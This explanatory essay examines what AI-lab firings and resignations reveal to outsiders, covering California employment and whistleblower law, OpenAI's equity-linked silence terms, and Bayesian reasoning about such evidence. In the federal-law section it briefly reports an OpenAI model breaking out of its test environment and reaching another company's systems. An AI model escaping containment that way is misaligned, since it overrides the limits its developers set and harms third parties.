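# What a firing tells outsiders about an AI lab, compared with a resignation

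## What is the difference between being fired and resigning?

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, do most of their safety work out of public view. Researchers who leave are among the few people who can describe that work from the inside, so outsiders look to departures to learn about the companies. In a firing, or dismissal, the employer ends the employment against the employee's wish, while in a resignation the employee ends it. A firing therefore shows first what the lab will not tolerate, and a resignation shows first what the employee believes or wants.

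KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, a short item from a North Dakota radio station, describes two departures from OpenAI that became public in the same week early in 2026. A researcher quit after two years over the company's new advertising strategy, writing in the New York Times that she saw in it "a potential for manipulating users". OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a planned release of AI erotica. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The researcher made the decision to leave and explained it herself, so anyone who trusts her honesty knows why she left. But her essay doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated her if she had stayed and kept objecting. OpenAI made the decision to fire the executive, so she can report only what the company told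 her and what she suspects.

Even a well-explained resignation gives only one person's reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, could not give Fortune (2024) the reasons of all the safety staff who had left. His informed guess was that they, like him, believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and was not ready for it.

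The main cases come from three companies. At Google, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left in December 2020, and her colleague Margaret Mitchell left in February 2021. At OpenAI, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. The company fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as The Information first reported. According to The Next Web's chronology, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, resigned that October. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive in the KFGO item. The firing of three more OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. At Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology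 chief Mira Murati, the technology chief, Barret Zoph, left in January 2026.

### At-will employment, layoffs and money

All three companies have their headquarters in California, where, as in most of the United States, employment is normally at will. Either side may end the job at any time and for any reason, except those the law forbids, such as the employee's age. The rule is in the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024). An employer needs no cause to fire someone, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000), and two decades of raises and good reviews do not by themselves change that. A contract or a company's written personnel policies can promise more protection. Without such a promise, a California lab can fire a researcher without finding any misconduct, so the bare fact of a firing does not prove that something serious happened.

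A layoff is also the employer's decision, but the reason is the job rather than the person who holds it. Bechtel, the engineering company in the *Guz* case, defined layoffs in its policy as terminations caused by less work, reorganisation or changed job requirements. In practice, a layoff can be hard to tell from a firing. Bechtel closed John Guz's six-person unit, moved its two youngest members to another office and laid off the rest. Guz suspected that Bechtel had chosen by age, but the court found the evidence too weak for a trial. A lab could similarly close a team to get rid of one critic. People can keep their jobs when their team closes, however. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, received the title of "chief futurist".

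Money affects what outsiders can infer from either kind of exit. Severance, a payment to a departing employee, often requires signing an agreement. Employees also earn equity, a stake in the company that usually takes the form of shares, in instalments over several years. They normally lose any equity they have not yet earned, called unvested equity, whether they resign or are fired. A researcher who resigns on principle may give up a great deal of money by choice, which is some evidence of real conviction, though weaker evidence if a rival lab will compensate them for the loss. A fired researcher does not choose to lose that equity, but may well have known the risk when speaking up.

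### Exits that fall between the two

Some resignations are effectively firings. A manager may tell a researcher that the company has decided to end their employment, but offer to let them resign first, perhaps with severance. The researcher then chooses little more than whether to resign or be fired. Outsiders who take such a resignation as a sign of the researcher's convictions are mistaken, because the lab decided that the researcher would leave.

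An employer can also force an employee to resign by making the job unbearable. Lawyers call this constructive dismissal, or constructive discharge in American usage. California law treats it as a firing, but the standard is high. In the California Supreme Court's *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch, Inc.* (1994), James Turner, a manager, lost his claim that the brewer had forced him out after he complained of illegal activity. He had resigned six days after receiving a "needs improvement" rating in December 1988. Under the court's test, the employer must have deliberately created, or knowingly allowed, conditions so bad that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt compelled to quit. Neither a poor rating nor a demotion with a pay cut is enough by itself.

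That bar is too high to be much use to someone trying to learn about a lab. A lab could move a researcher to other work, cut the computing power for the project and refuse permission to publish, and if the researcher then quit, a court might well still see an ordinary resignation. Anyone asking how the lab treats its critics would want to know about each of those steps, but the lab is unlikely to volunteer them. In *Turner*, the California Supreme Court remarked that direct evidence that an employer meant to cause a resignation is rare, because self-interest keeps employers quiet about it.

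Some announcements say that a company and an employee "parted ways", which leaves out who ended the employment. Murati used the phrase about Zoph in January 2026. OpenAI, which hired Zoph and two colleagues at once, said that the move had been in the works for several weeks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). These statements could both be true whether Zoph resigned or was fired as he was about to leave. Kahn and Goldman (2026) call the departures "defections" in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, which implies that the employees chose to leave.

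OpenAI used the same phrase in October 2026, when it wrote "Last week we parted ways with Jasmine, Mikita, and Tomek" in a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Nobody doubted that the company had fired them, but ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a disagreement about why. Because the phrase can describe a dismissal, a resignation or a negotiated departure, outsiders should not infer anything from it until they know who made the decision.

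### Pretext and mixed motive

Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern or reporting wrongdoing. Companies do not announce that a firing is retaliation, so the argument afterward is usually about whether the stated reason is the real one.

Ana tests models for dangerous abilities at an AI lab. In March she writes a memo arguing that one of the lab's tests is too easy to pass, and she brings it up at meetings until the leadership is tired of hearing about it. In May she breaks the lab's rules by emailing a file of test results to a university collaborator without clearance. In June the lab fires her and says she mishandled confidential information.

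If the lab fires everyone who sends out such a file, then the stated reason is the real one, and the leadership's irritation made no difference. But suppose three colleagues sent similar files that spring and got a reminder about the rules, while the leadership had decided in April to get rid of Ana and was waiting for an occasion. Then the file is a pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one. Pretext is hard to see from outside because everything the lab said about the file is still true. Outsiders can't rule it out by confirming that Ana broke the rule. They would learn much more from how the lab treated other people who broke the same rule.

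Both the file and the memo may have mattered. Perhaps the file alone would have earned Ana a written warning and the memo alone nothing worse than cold looks, but together they got her fired. Lawyers call this a mixed motive, meaning that a permitted reason and a forbidden one both contributed to the decision. *California Supreme Court Eliminates Damages in FEHA Discrimination Cases* (2013), by the law firm Orrick, describes a typical dispute, in which the city of Santa Monica dismissed a bus driver for poor performance shortly after she told her supervisor that she was pregnant. A firing with mixed motives has no single reason, so it makes more sense to ask whether the lab would have fired Ana if she had never written the memo. That question can have a clear answer even when nobody can say how much each motive mattered.

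If the lab's story about the file turned out to be false, suspicion would rise, since an employer that lies about its reasons probably has something to hide. But it might be hiding something other than retaliation, such as a personal quarrel or a budget cut it did not want to admit. In *Guz*, the California Supreme Court noted that the statutes in question forbid discrimination, not lying. The court did list signs that a stated reason may be false, including explanations that shift, contradict one another or have no basis in fact. Guz thought he had found such a shift, because his manager had spoken of cutting costs while his layoff letter referred to a "downturn in our workload". The court gave this little weight, since Guz had largely conceded that cost and his unit's performance were the true reasons for closing it. A change of wording between two company statements is little more than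 a reason to look further.

### Three separate questions

Readers of the news about Ana may want to know why she left, how the lab treats people who raise concerns, or whether the test really was too easy. Each question needs different evidence, so answering one doesn't settle the others. The lab's internal messages from April and May, and its handling of the three colleagues, would show why Ana lost her job. To learn how the lab treats people who raise concerns, an outsider has to look beyond Ana to others, such as the colleagues who signed her memo and employees who objected to other things in other years. To find out whether the test was too easy, someone has to examine the test itself, and Ana's carelessness with a file and the leadership's temper are irrelevant to the result.

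Any combination of answers is possible. Ana may have lost her job purely over the file, at a lab that promoted the colleagues who signed the memo, and the memo may have been right. Or the lab may have behaved badly by firing her to silence her, even though the memo misread the test and the test was sound. If Ana had resigned in protest, her letter would largely settle why she left. It would also give her account of how the leadership received the memo, which other people could confirm or dispute. Whether the test was sound would remain as uncertain as before.

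Something similar happened at the paint maker PPG, where Wallen Lawson looked after the company's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. After his evaluations turned unfavourable, PPG put him on a performance improvement plan in 2017, according to *Appellate Reports*, a column in *Advocate*, a magazine for trial lawyers. At about the same time, his supervisor began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint in shades no customer had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson told the supervisor he objected and filed two anonymous complaints with the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, according to Weisenfeld (2022) in *California Supreme Court Eases Path for Whistleblowing Employees*, but it also fired Lawson.

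Lawson sued for retaliation, and in 2022 the California Supreme Court used his case to settle which standard of proof applies to such claims. The standard is hard for employers to meet, but PPG met it. That November a federal judge found that Lawson had missed sales goals and scored poorly on store inspections even before he reported the supervisor, according to Bloomberg Law's *PPG Wins Retaliation Suit Despite Worker-Friendly Proof Standard* (2022). PPG's own response suggests that Lawson was right about the paint, but on the judge's finding the company had sufficient reason to fire him anyway. An outsider can't learn much from this about how PPG treats people who use its hotline without knowing what happened to the other employees who called it.

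## What can the company and the fired employee say afterwards?

After Ana's lab fires her over the file, the lab knows how it made the decision and Ana knows what she was warning about. Neither can publish everything, but the law restricts Ana much more than it restricts the lab, and a company could disclose most of what it withholds after a firing.

### What the company may say

Companies often answer questions about a firing by saying that they do not discuss "personnel matters". No general law in California forbids a private employer to say why it fired someone, and section 1053 of the state's Labor Code expressly allows an employer to give a truthful statement of the reason on request. A lab that explains some firings could also explain others. OpenAI gave a reason for firing Beiermeister, and in October 2026 it defended the firing of the three safety researchers by alleging a "breach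 of trust", as CBS News reported.

The best-known risk of explaining a firing is a suit for defamation, which means making a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Truth is a complete defence, but a company may believe an accusation that it could not prove in court. The wording also matters, because evidence that Ana emailed a file without clearance does not necessarily prove that she "leaked" or "stole" it. In California, a defendant sued over speech on a public issue can ask a judge to dismiss a weak suit early and make the other side pay the legal fees. A lab with good evidence therefore runs a limited legal risk by publishing its reasons, although even a suit that it wins takes time and attention.

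Section 47(c) of the California Civil Code provides another defence, called qualified privilege. It protects even a false statement if the speaker makes it without malice to someone who shares an interest in the subject. Malice here means ill will or a lack of reasonable grounds for believing the statement. The section specifically covers an employer who answers a prospective employer's questions about someone's job performance on the basis of credible evidence. The privilege can also cover a manager who tells the team why a colleague has left. It does not normally cover statements to the general public, so a lab can safely tell its staff things that it would not tell a newspaper.

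The law requires companies to keep some details of a firing private. California's medical privacy law restricts what an employer may disclose about an employee's health, and the state constitution's right to privacy applies to private companies, not just the government. The state's anti-discrimination rules also require employers to keep harassment and discrimination complaints confidential as far as possible. In Beiermeister's case, OpenAI could hardly have published its evidence of discrimination without exposing the male colleague. These duties cover particular facts, such as a medical leave or a complainant's name, so they do not stop a lab from saying that someone broke a rule about files.

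A lab may also withhold details to protect a colleague who reported a leak, or to avoid revealing how it monitors its computers. This is usually a choice, though a reasonable one. A company can also bind itself by contract, for instance by promising in a severance agreement not to criticise the departing employee. Securities rules require listed companies to announce some executives' departures, but not those of ordinary researchers.

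Lawyers also advise companies to say little because any statement can become evidence in a later lawsuit. If the press office blames a reorganisation and the dismissal letter blames misconduct, the employee's lawyer will cite the difference as evidence of pretext. Lawyers give this advice whether the company is hiding retaliation or has done nothing wrong, so outsiders should not take a refusal to comment as a sign of guilt.

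### What the fired employee may say

Employees at AI labs generally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still binds them after they leave, even if they were fired unfairly. It can cover almost all non-public information about the company's research and products, including test results for an unreleased model and the messages in which colleagues argued about them. If a former employee publishes this material, the company can sue for breach of contract and ask a court to stop further publication.

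Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method easily fits this definition. The mere fact that a lab skipped a safety test fits less easily, since a rival would gain little from it, but a memo about the skipped test might also describe the model in ways that do qualify. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, if the disclosure was wilful and malicious, a court can add a penalty of up to twice the ordinary damages on top of those damages. Deliberate theft of trade secrets can also be a crime. An employee often cannot tell in advance which parts of the memo a judge would consider trade secrets, which is a reason to stay silent about all of it.

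Severance brings further limits. An employer usually does not owe a fired employee severance, so it can ask for something in return. It typically asks for a release, in which the employee gives up the right to sue, and often for a non-disparagement agreement, which has long been a staple of severance contracts (Fortune, 2023). Non-disparagement agreements restrict more than confidentiality agreements because they also cover opinions and facts that are already public. One would prevent Ana from saying that her lab's leadership cared too little about safety, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow.

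In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together, ruled against broad clauses of this kind in severance agreements. Fortune predicted that the ruling would effectively invalidate the clauses if the federal courts upheld it. In 2024 a federal appeals court enforced the order against the employer, but on narrower grounds and without endorsing the board's broader rule. The law the board enforces also excludes supervisors and managers, which may well include people who lead safety teams.

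### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

OpenAI's exit documents put its employees' vested equity at risk. Employees have already earned vested equity, unlike severance, and they normally keep it when they leave a company. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

The founding papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it wide powers to take equity back. OpenAI also gave departing employees a release to sign, which banned them from criticising it. Kelsey Piper of Vox described the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quoted the same day. The ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth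 millions of dollars. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, a summary of Vox's later reporting, adds that some departing employees had only a week to decide.

The secrecy clause hid the practice, because anyone who had signed would break the agreement by describing it. It became public after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million. Until then, outsiders could not have known that many former OpenAI employees were under such a ban, and might reasonably have taken their silence for contentment.

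Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May in a post that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he "did not know this was happening". The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the powers over equity. According to Gizmodo, the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had also reportedly signed such provisions, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had reportedly signed the restrictive agreement itself. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the provisions, but it does show that he had approved papers containing them, and that they were not just something a junior lawyer had added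 to an exit form.

The same Wednesday, Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and release former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of former employees.

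In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Employees need bargaining power to get that promise, so the exception for mutual provisions may have left senior people, who tend to know the most, still unable to speak. In the statement that Quartz quoted, OpenAI also promised to remove the clause from its "standard" documents, which leaves room for one in an individually negotiated deal.

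OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depended on occasional sales that the company organised, called tender offers. Anyone it excluded would keep their shares but might be unable to sell them. In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would give up any terms that let it punish critics in this way, and whether it would promise not to enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

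### The "Right to Warn" letter and later terms

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Seven gave their names, including Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and William Saunders. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

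The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let current and former employees raise these concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Under the last and most contentious principle, companies would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first if an adequate one existed.

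OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both channels are internal, but the signers had asked for one that also led outside the company.

Labs rarely publish their severance agreements, so outsiders know the current terms mainly from the companies' promises. OpenAI made its promise in May 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety commitment, the company promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety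 concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The promise about disclosure helps outsiders most, because a person who is allowed to reveal the clause can at least explain their silence. Companies can rewrite these policies, but for labs in California, state law now sets minimum protections.

### Speech that a contract cannot forbid

Several laws override confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Each of them protects only certain subjects, and most protect only certain listeners.

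Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission's staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. An AI researcher can use the rule to report a safety problem only if it involves a possible breach of securities law, for instance if the lab may have misled investors about its testing.

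The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit if the documents stay under seal, out of public view. The immunity does not cover giving the secret to a journalist.

Under California's SB 331, in force since 2022, an employer generally cannot use a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment or retaliation. The employee may discuss them with anyone, including the press. The employer must also tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The law makes an exception for settlements of claims the employee has already filed, and employers may still protect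 trade secrets. Ana could therefore say publicly that she believed her lab had illegally retaliated against her. The law would not protect her if she published the flaws in a test, unless those flaws were evidence of something unlawful.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law that deals directly with AI risk. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting certain dangers, and they may not retaliate against one who does. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. That definition may exclude many people who might notice a problem,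 such as an engineer on a product team.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping control. Beiermeister's objections to AI erotica would be hard to fit into this definition, even if they were sound.

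The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or the public. Because it refers throughout to employees, it is less clear how far it protects someone who first speaks up after being fired. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

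California's SB 53 has made it much easier to protect employees who report that a large lab broke its own safety framework. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. If one of them skips a test it promised there, it may be breaking state law, and an employee can report that without having to predict a catastrophe. These developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

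No comparable federal law exists for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It was stalled in committee in January 2026, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for it. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

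In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version of the whistleblower bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors. A separate House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), has its own section against retaliation. By early December attention had moved to bills that would let the government test and block models, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill when its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

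### How a California court tests a claim of retaliation

A fired employee who believes a lab has broken one of these laws can sue. The main California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers from retaliating against someone who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation of the law. The report may go to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

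For years California courts disagreed about how to test such claims. Many used a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court discrimination case. The employee first shows grounds for suspicion, the employer then offers a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. Wallen Lawson, the PPG employee who objected to the mistinted paint, at first lost at the third step.

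The California Supreme Court rejected that approach for whistleblower claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, in an opinion by Kruger (2022). The state legislature had written a different test into section 1102.6 of the Labor Code in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation was a contributing factor in the firing. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a much higher standard, which requires the court to find the employer's claim highly probable.

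The old test assumed that a firing has one true reason, so it fits mixed motives poorly. Kruger explained that under section 1102.6, an employee can meet the first burden even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as a retaliatory reason also contributed. PPG objected that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. The court answered that an employer can still win before trial by showing that it would have made the same decision, and that any complaint about the low bar should go to the legislature. SB 53 uses the same two burdens for the employees it covers.

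If Ana sues, she has to show that the memo probably contributed to the decision, perhaps with a message from April in which a manager complained about it. She no longer has to prove that the emailed file was an excuse. The lab must then produce strong evidence that it would have fired her for the file alone. It will struggle to do that if three colleagues sent similar files and got only a reminder.

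But Ana may never reach that stage, because the law protects only certain kinds of reports. Saying that a test is too easy does not by itself report a violation of any law. Depending on her job, the two statutes may not protect her unless the weak test broke the lab's published framework or pointed to a catastrophic risk. If neither statute applies, the lab could win even if it fired her because of the memo.

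This limits what outsiders can learn from a verdict. A win for the lab might mean that the memo played no part in the firing, that it did but the lab would have fired Ana anyway, or that the law did not protect the memo. Only the court's reasoning shows which of these it found. A win for Ana would tell outsiders more about why she lost her job, because it would mean that the lab had failed to show that the file was enough.

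### What stays out of the public record

Few disputes reach a verdict. Employment contracts often require claims to go to arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case, and Sayidali and colleagues note that companies use such clauses to keep disputes out of view. A severance agreement with a release can prevent a claim from being filed at all. Without a lawsuit, neither side has to hand over relevant documents through discovery.

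Often neither side can easily publish the facts that would help most. Ana's lab could best defend itself by showing how it had treated other people who sent out files, but that would disclose the disciplinary records of employees not involved in the dispute. Ana may know about some of those cases, but probably from confidential messages. She is also unlikely to have seen what the leadership wrote about her in April.

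If the file was sensitive, the lab cannot publish it as proof without doing the damage itself, and Ana cannot publish it to prove that it was harmless without repeating the offence. The October 2026 firings at OpenAI left outsiders in much the same position. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three researchers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the mishandling was without knowing what the information contained. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the firings showed that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

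Because of these limits, the two sides' public accounts usually look unequal. Ana can describe her worries, the meetings and her firing in detail, as long as she leaves out the technical content. The lab says in two sentences that she broke its rules and that it disputes her account. These accounts do little to show whether the lab fired her for the memo or for the file, though readers may think Ana is more honest because her story is fuller. The lab's lawyers would approve the same two sentences in either case. Ana would also tell much the same story, since she did write the memo and may sincerely believe that it cost her the job.

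## How much should a firing or a resignation change an outsider's view of a lab?

An outsider who reads that a lab has fired Ana can estimate how much more often such firings happen at labs that suppress safety concerns than at other labs, even without seeing the file she sent or what her managers wrote about her. The outsider can then use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much that estimate should change their view of the lab.

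### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain lab suppresses safety concerns, meaning that it regularly silences or punishes staff who raise them. The chance that it does not is 70%, so the odds are 3 to 7. When news arrives, the outsider multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the lab suppresses concerns than if it does not:

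odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a percentage, divide the first number by the sum of the two.

The example uses invented numbers. Nobody has measured these rates at AI labs, although researchers have measured similar ones in other fields. Each year, a lab that suppresses concerns fires 4 in every 100 safety researchers who speak up, and any other lab fires 1 in 100, for ordinary reasons such as poor work. A firing is therefore four times as likely at a lab that suppresses concerns. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds that the lab suppresses concerns from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a rise in probability from 30% to 63%.

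Now suppose that 10 in 100 outspoken researchers at a suppressing lab resign each year and criticise it publicly, compared with 5 in 100 at any other lab, where people may still leave because they dislike the strategy. The ratio is 2, so the odds become 6 to 7, and the chance that the lab is a suppressing one rises only to 46%. Critical resignations are more common than firings at both kinds of lab, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two labs' rates.

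Other equally plausible rates reverse the result. A lab that suppresses criticism but has cautious lawyers might give its critics dull work until they quit, because firing them would attract reporters and lawsuits. Another lab might tolerate criticism but be so strict about secrecy that it regularly fires careless people, some of whom happen to be outspoken. The second pair of rows in the table uses rates of this kind.

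| Departure | Suppressing lab, per 100 a year | Other lab, per 100 a year | Likelihood ratio | Chance of suppression, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing, first rates | 4 | 1 | 4 | 63% |
| Critical resignation, first rates | 10 | 5 | 2 | 46% |
| Firing, second rates | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Critical resignation, second rates | 12 | 2 | 6 | 72% |

Neither a firing nor a resignation is always the stronger evidence. Anyone who says a firing is more damning than a resignation is making a claim about how labs behave, and needs evidence for it.

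A reader's conclusion also depends on their starting estimate. With a ratio of 4, a reader who began at 10% ends at 31%, and one who began at 60% ends at 86%, so the two could agree about everything that happened to Ana and still disagree about her lab.

The number of people who spoke up and kept their jobs also matters. The ratio of 4 applies to news about one particular researcher. If a lab has 100 outspoken researchers and fires exactly one of them in a year, the firing is evidence in the lab's favour. A suppressing lab would fire four on average and, if each firing were independent of the others, would fire exactly one in only about 7% of years, compared with about 37% for any other lab. The chance of suppression therefore falls from 30% to about 8%. Newspapers report the firing but not the 99 people who stayed, so their readers are likely to become more suspicious of the lab when they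 should become less so.

A firing should hardly change anyone's view of whether Ana was right about the test. A lab may be more eager to silence a correct warning than a mistaken one, but people are also more likely to lose patience with a critic who is wrong.

### When the lab proves that someone broke a rule

A lab can best answer an accusation of retaliation by proving that the employee broke a rule. How much that proof should reassure outsiders depends on how many other employees have also broken rules.

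Suppose an outsider puts the odds at 1 to 1 that Ana's firing was retaliation rather than an ordinary firing. Retaliation here means that the lab would have kept her if she had not written the memo. Suppose also that 90% of ordinary firings rest on a breach the lab can prove, and the rest on something else, such as weak performance. These numbers are also invented. A lab that wants to retaliate first has to find a breach, so it searches Ana's email and files.

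If such a search would find a breach by 60% of the staff, the lab has a 60% chance of finding one by Ana. Proof of a breach is then 60/90, or two thirds, as probable under retaliation as under an ordinary firing. The odds of retaliation fall to 2 to 3, a 40% chance, so the proof does little to clear the lab. If the search would find a breach by only 5% of the staff, the ratio is 5/90, or 1 to 18, and the chance of retaliation falls to about 5%. The two cases differ only in her colleagues' conduct, since Ana did the same thing in both and the evidence against her is equally solid.

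A wide search can find something on most people even if each rule is rarely broken. If there are ten rules, and each employee has an independent one in ten chance of having broken each, about 65% of employees have broken at least one. Outsiders should therefore ask whether the lab began its inquiry because of the breach or found the breach after it had begun looking. If a university had told the lab about Ana's email, the lab would have had a reason to look at it that had nothing to do with her memo.

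Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company found his alleged leak by going through all his communications. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, argued that if this was the worst the company could find, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than the typical AI lab employee. That inference is fair if the search happened as Aschenbrenner describes, but thezvi also noted that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

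Selective enforcement, where a company punishes one person for something it overlooks in others, is much stronger evidence than the breach itself. Suppose the outsider puts the chance that Ana's firing was retaliation at 40%, then learns that the three colleagues who sent similar files got only a reminder. If 60% of retaliatory firings would show such a contrast, against 10% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds of retaliation rise from 2:3 to 12:3, which is a chance of 80%.

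The comparison works only if the colleagues did much the same thing. If their files held routine scores and Ana's described how to get dangerous advice out of an unreleased model, or if Ana had already had a warning, an ordinary lab might well treat her differently. Outsiders usually don't know these details. A lab that wants to be believed could publish anonymous figures on how many employees broke the rule in the past two years and what happened to them.

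### Statements that anyone would make

After most disputed firings, the employee alleges retaliation and the company denies it. If these statements are equally probable whether or not the company retaliated, they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an outsider's view. Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal "neutral" in *Good News and Bad News*.

OpenAI's denial in October 2026 should barely change an outsider's view. According to ABC News, the company wrote that the firings of Korbak, Wang and Balesni "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." An honest company would say that, but nearly any company that had retaliated would also say it rather than admit the retaliation. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. His statement is also weak evidence, because most people who lose their jobs after raising concerns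 would suspect the same, whether or not they were right.

A statement is stronger evidence when it differs from what the speaker would say whether or not it was true. If Ana admits that she broke the rule, outsiders have good reason to believe her on that point, because the admission hurts her. If the lab admits that her managers disliked the memo but insists that it would have fired her for the file alone, its account is also more believable than a blanket denial.

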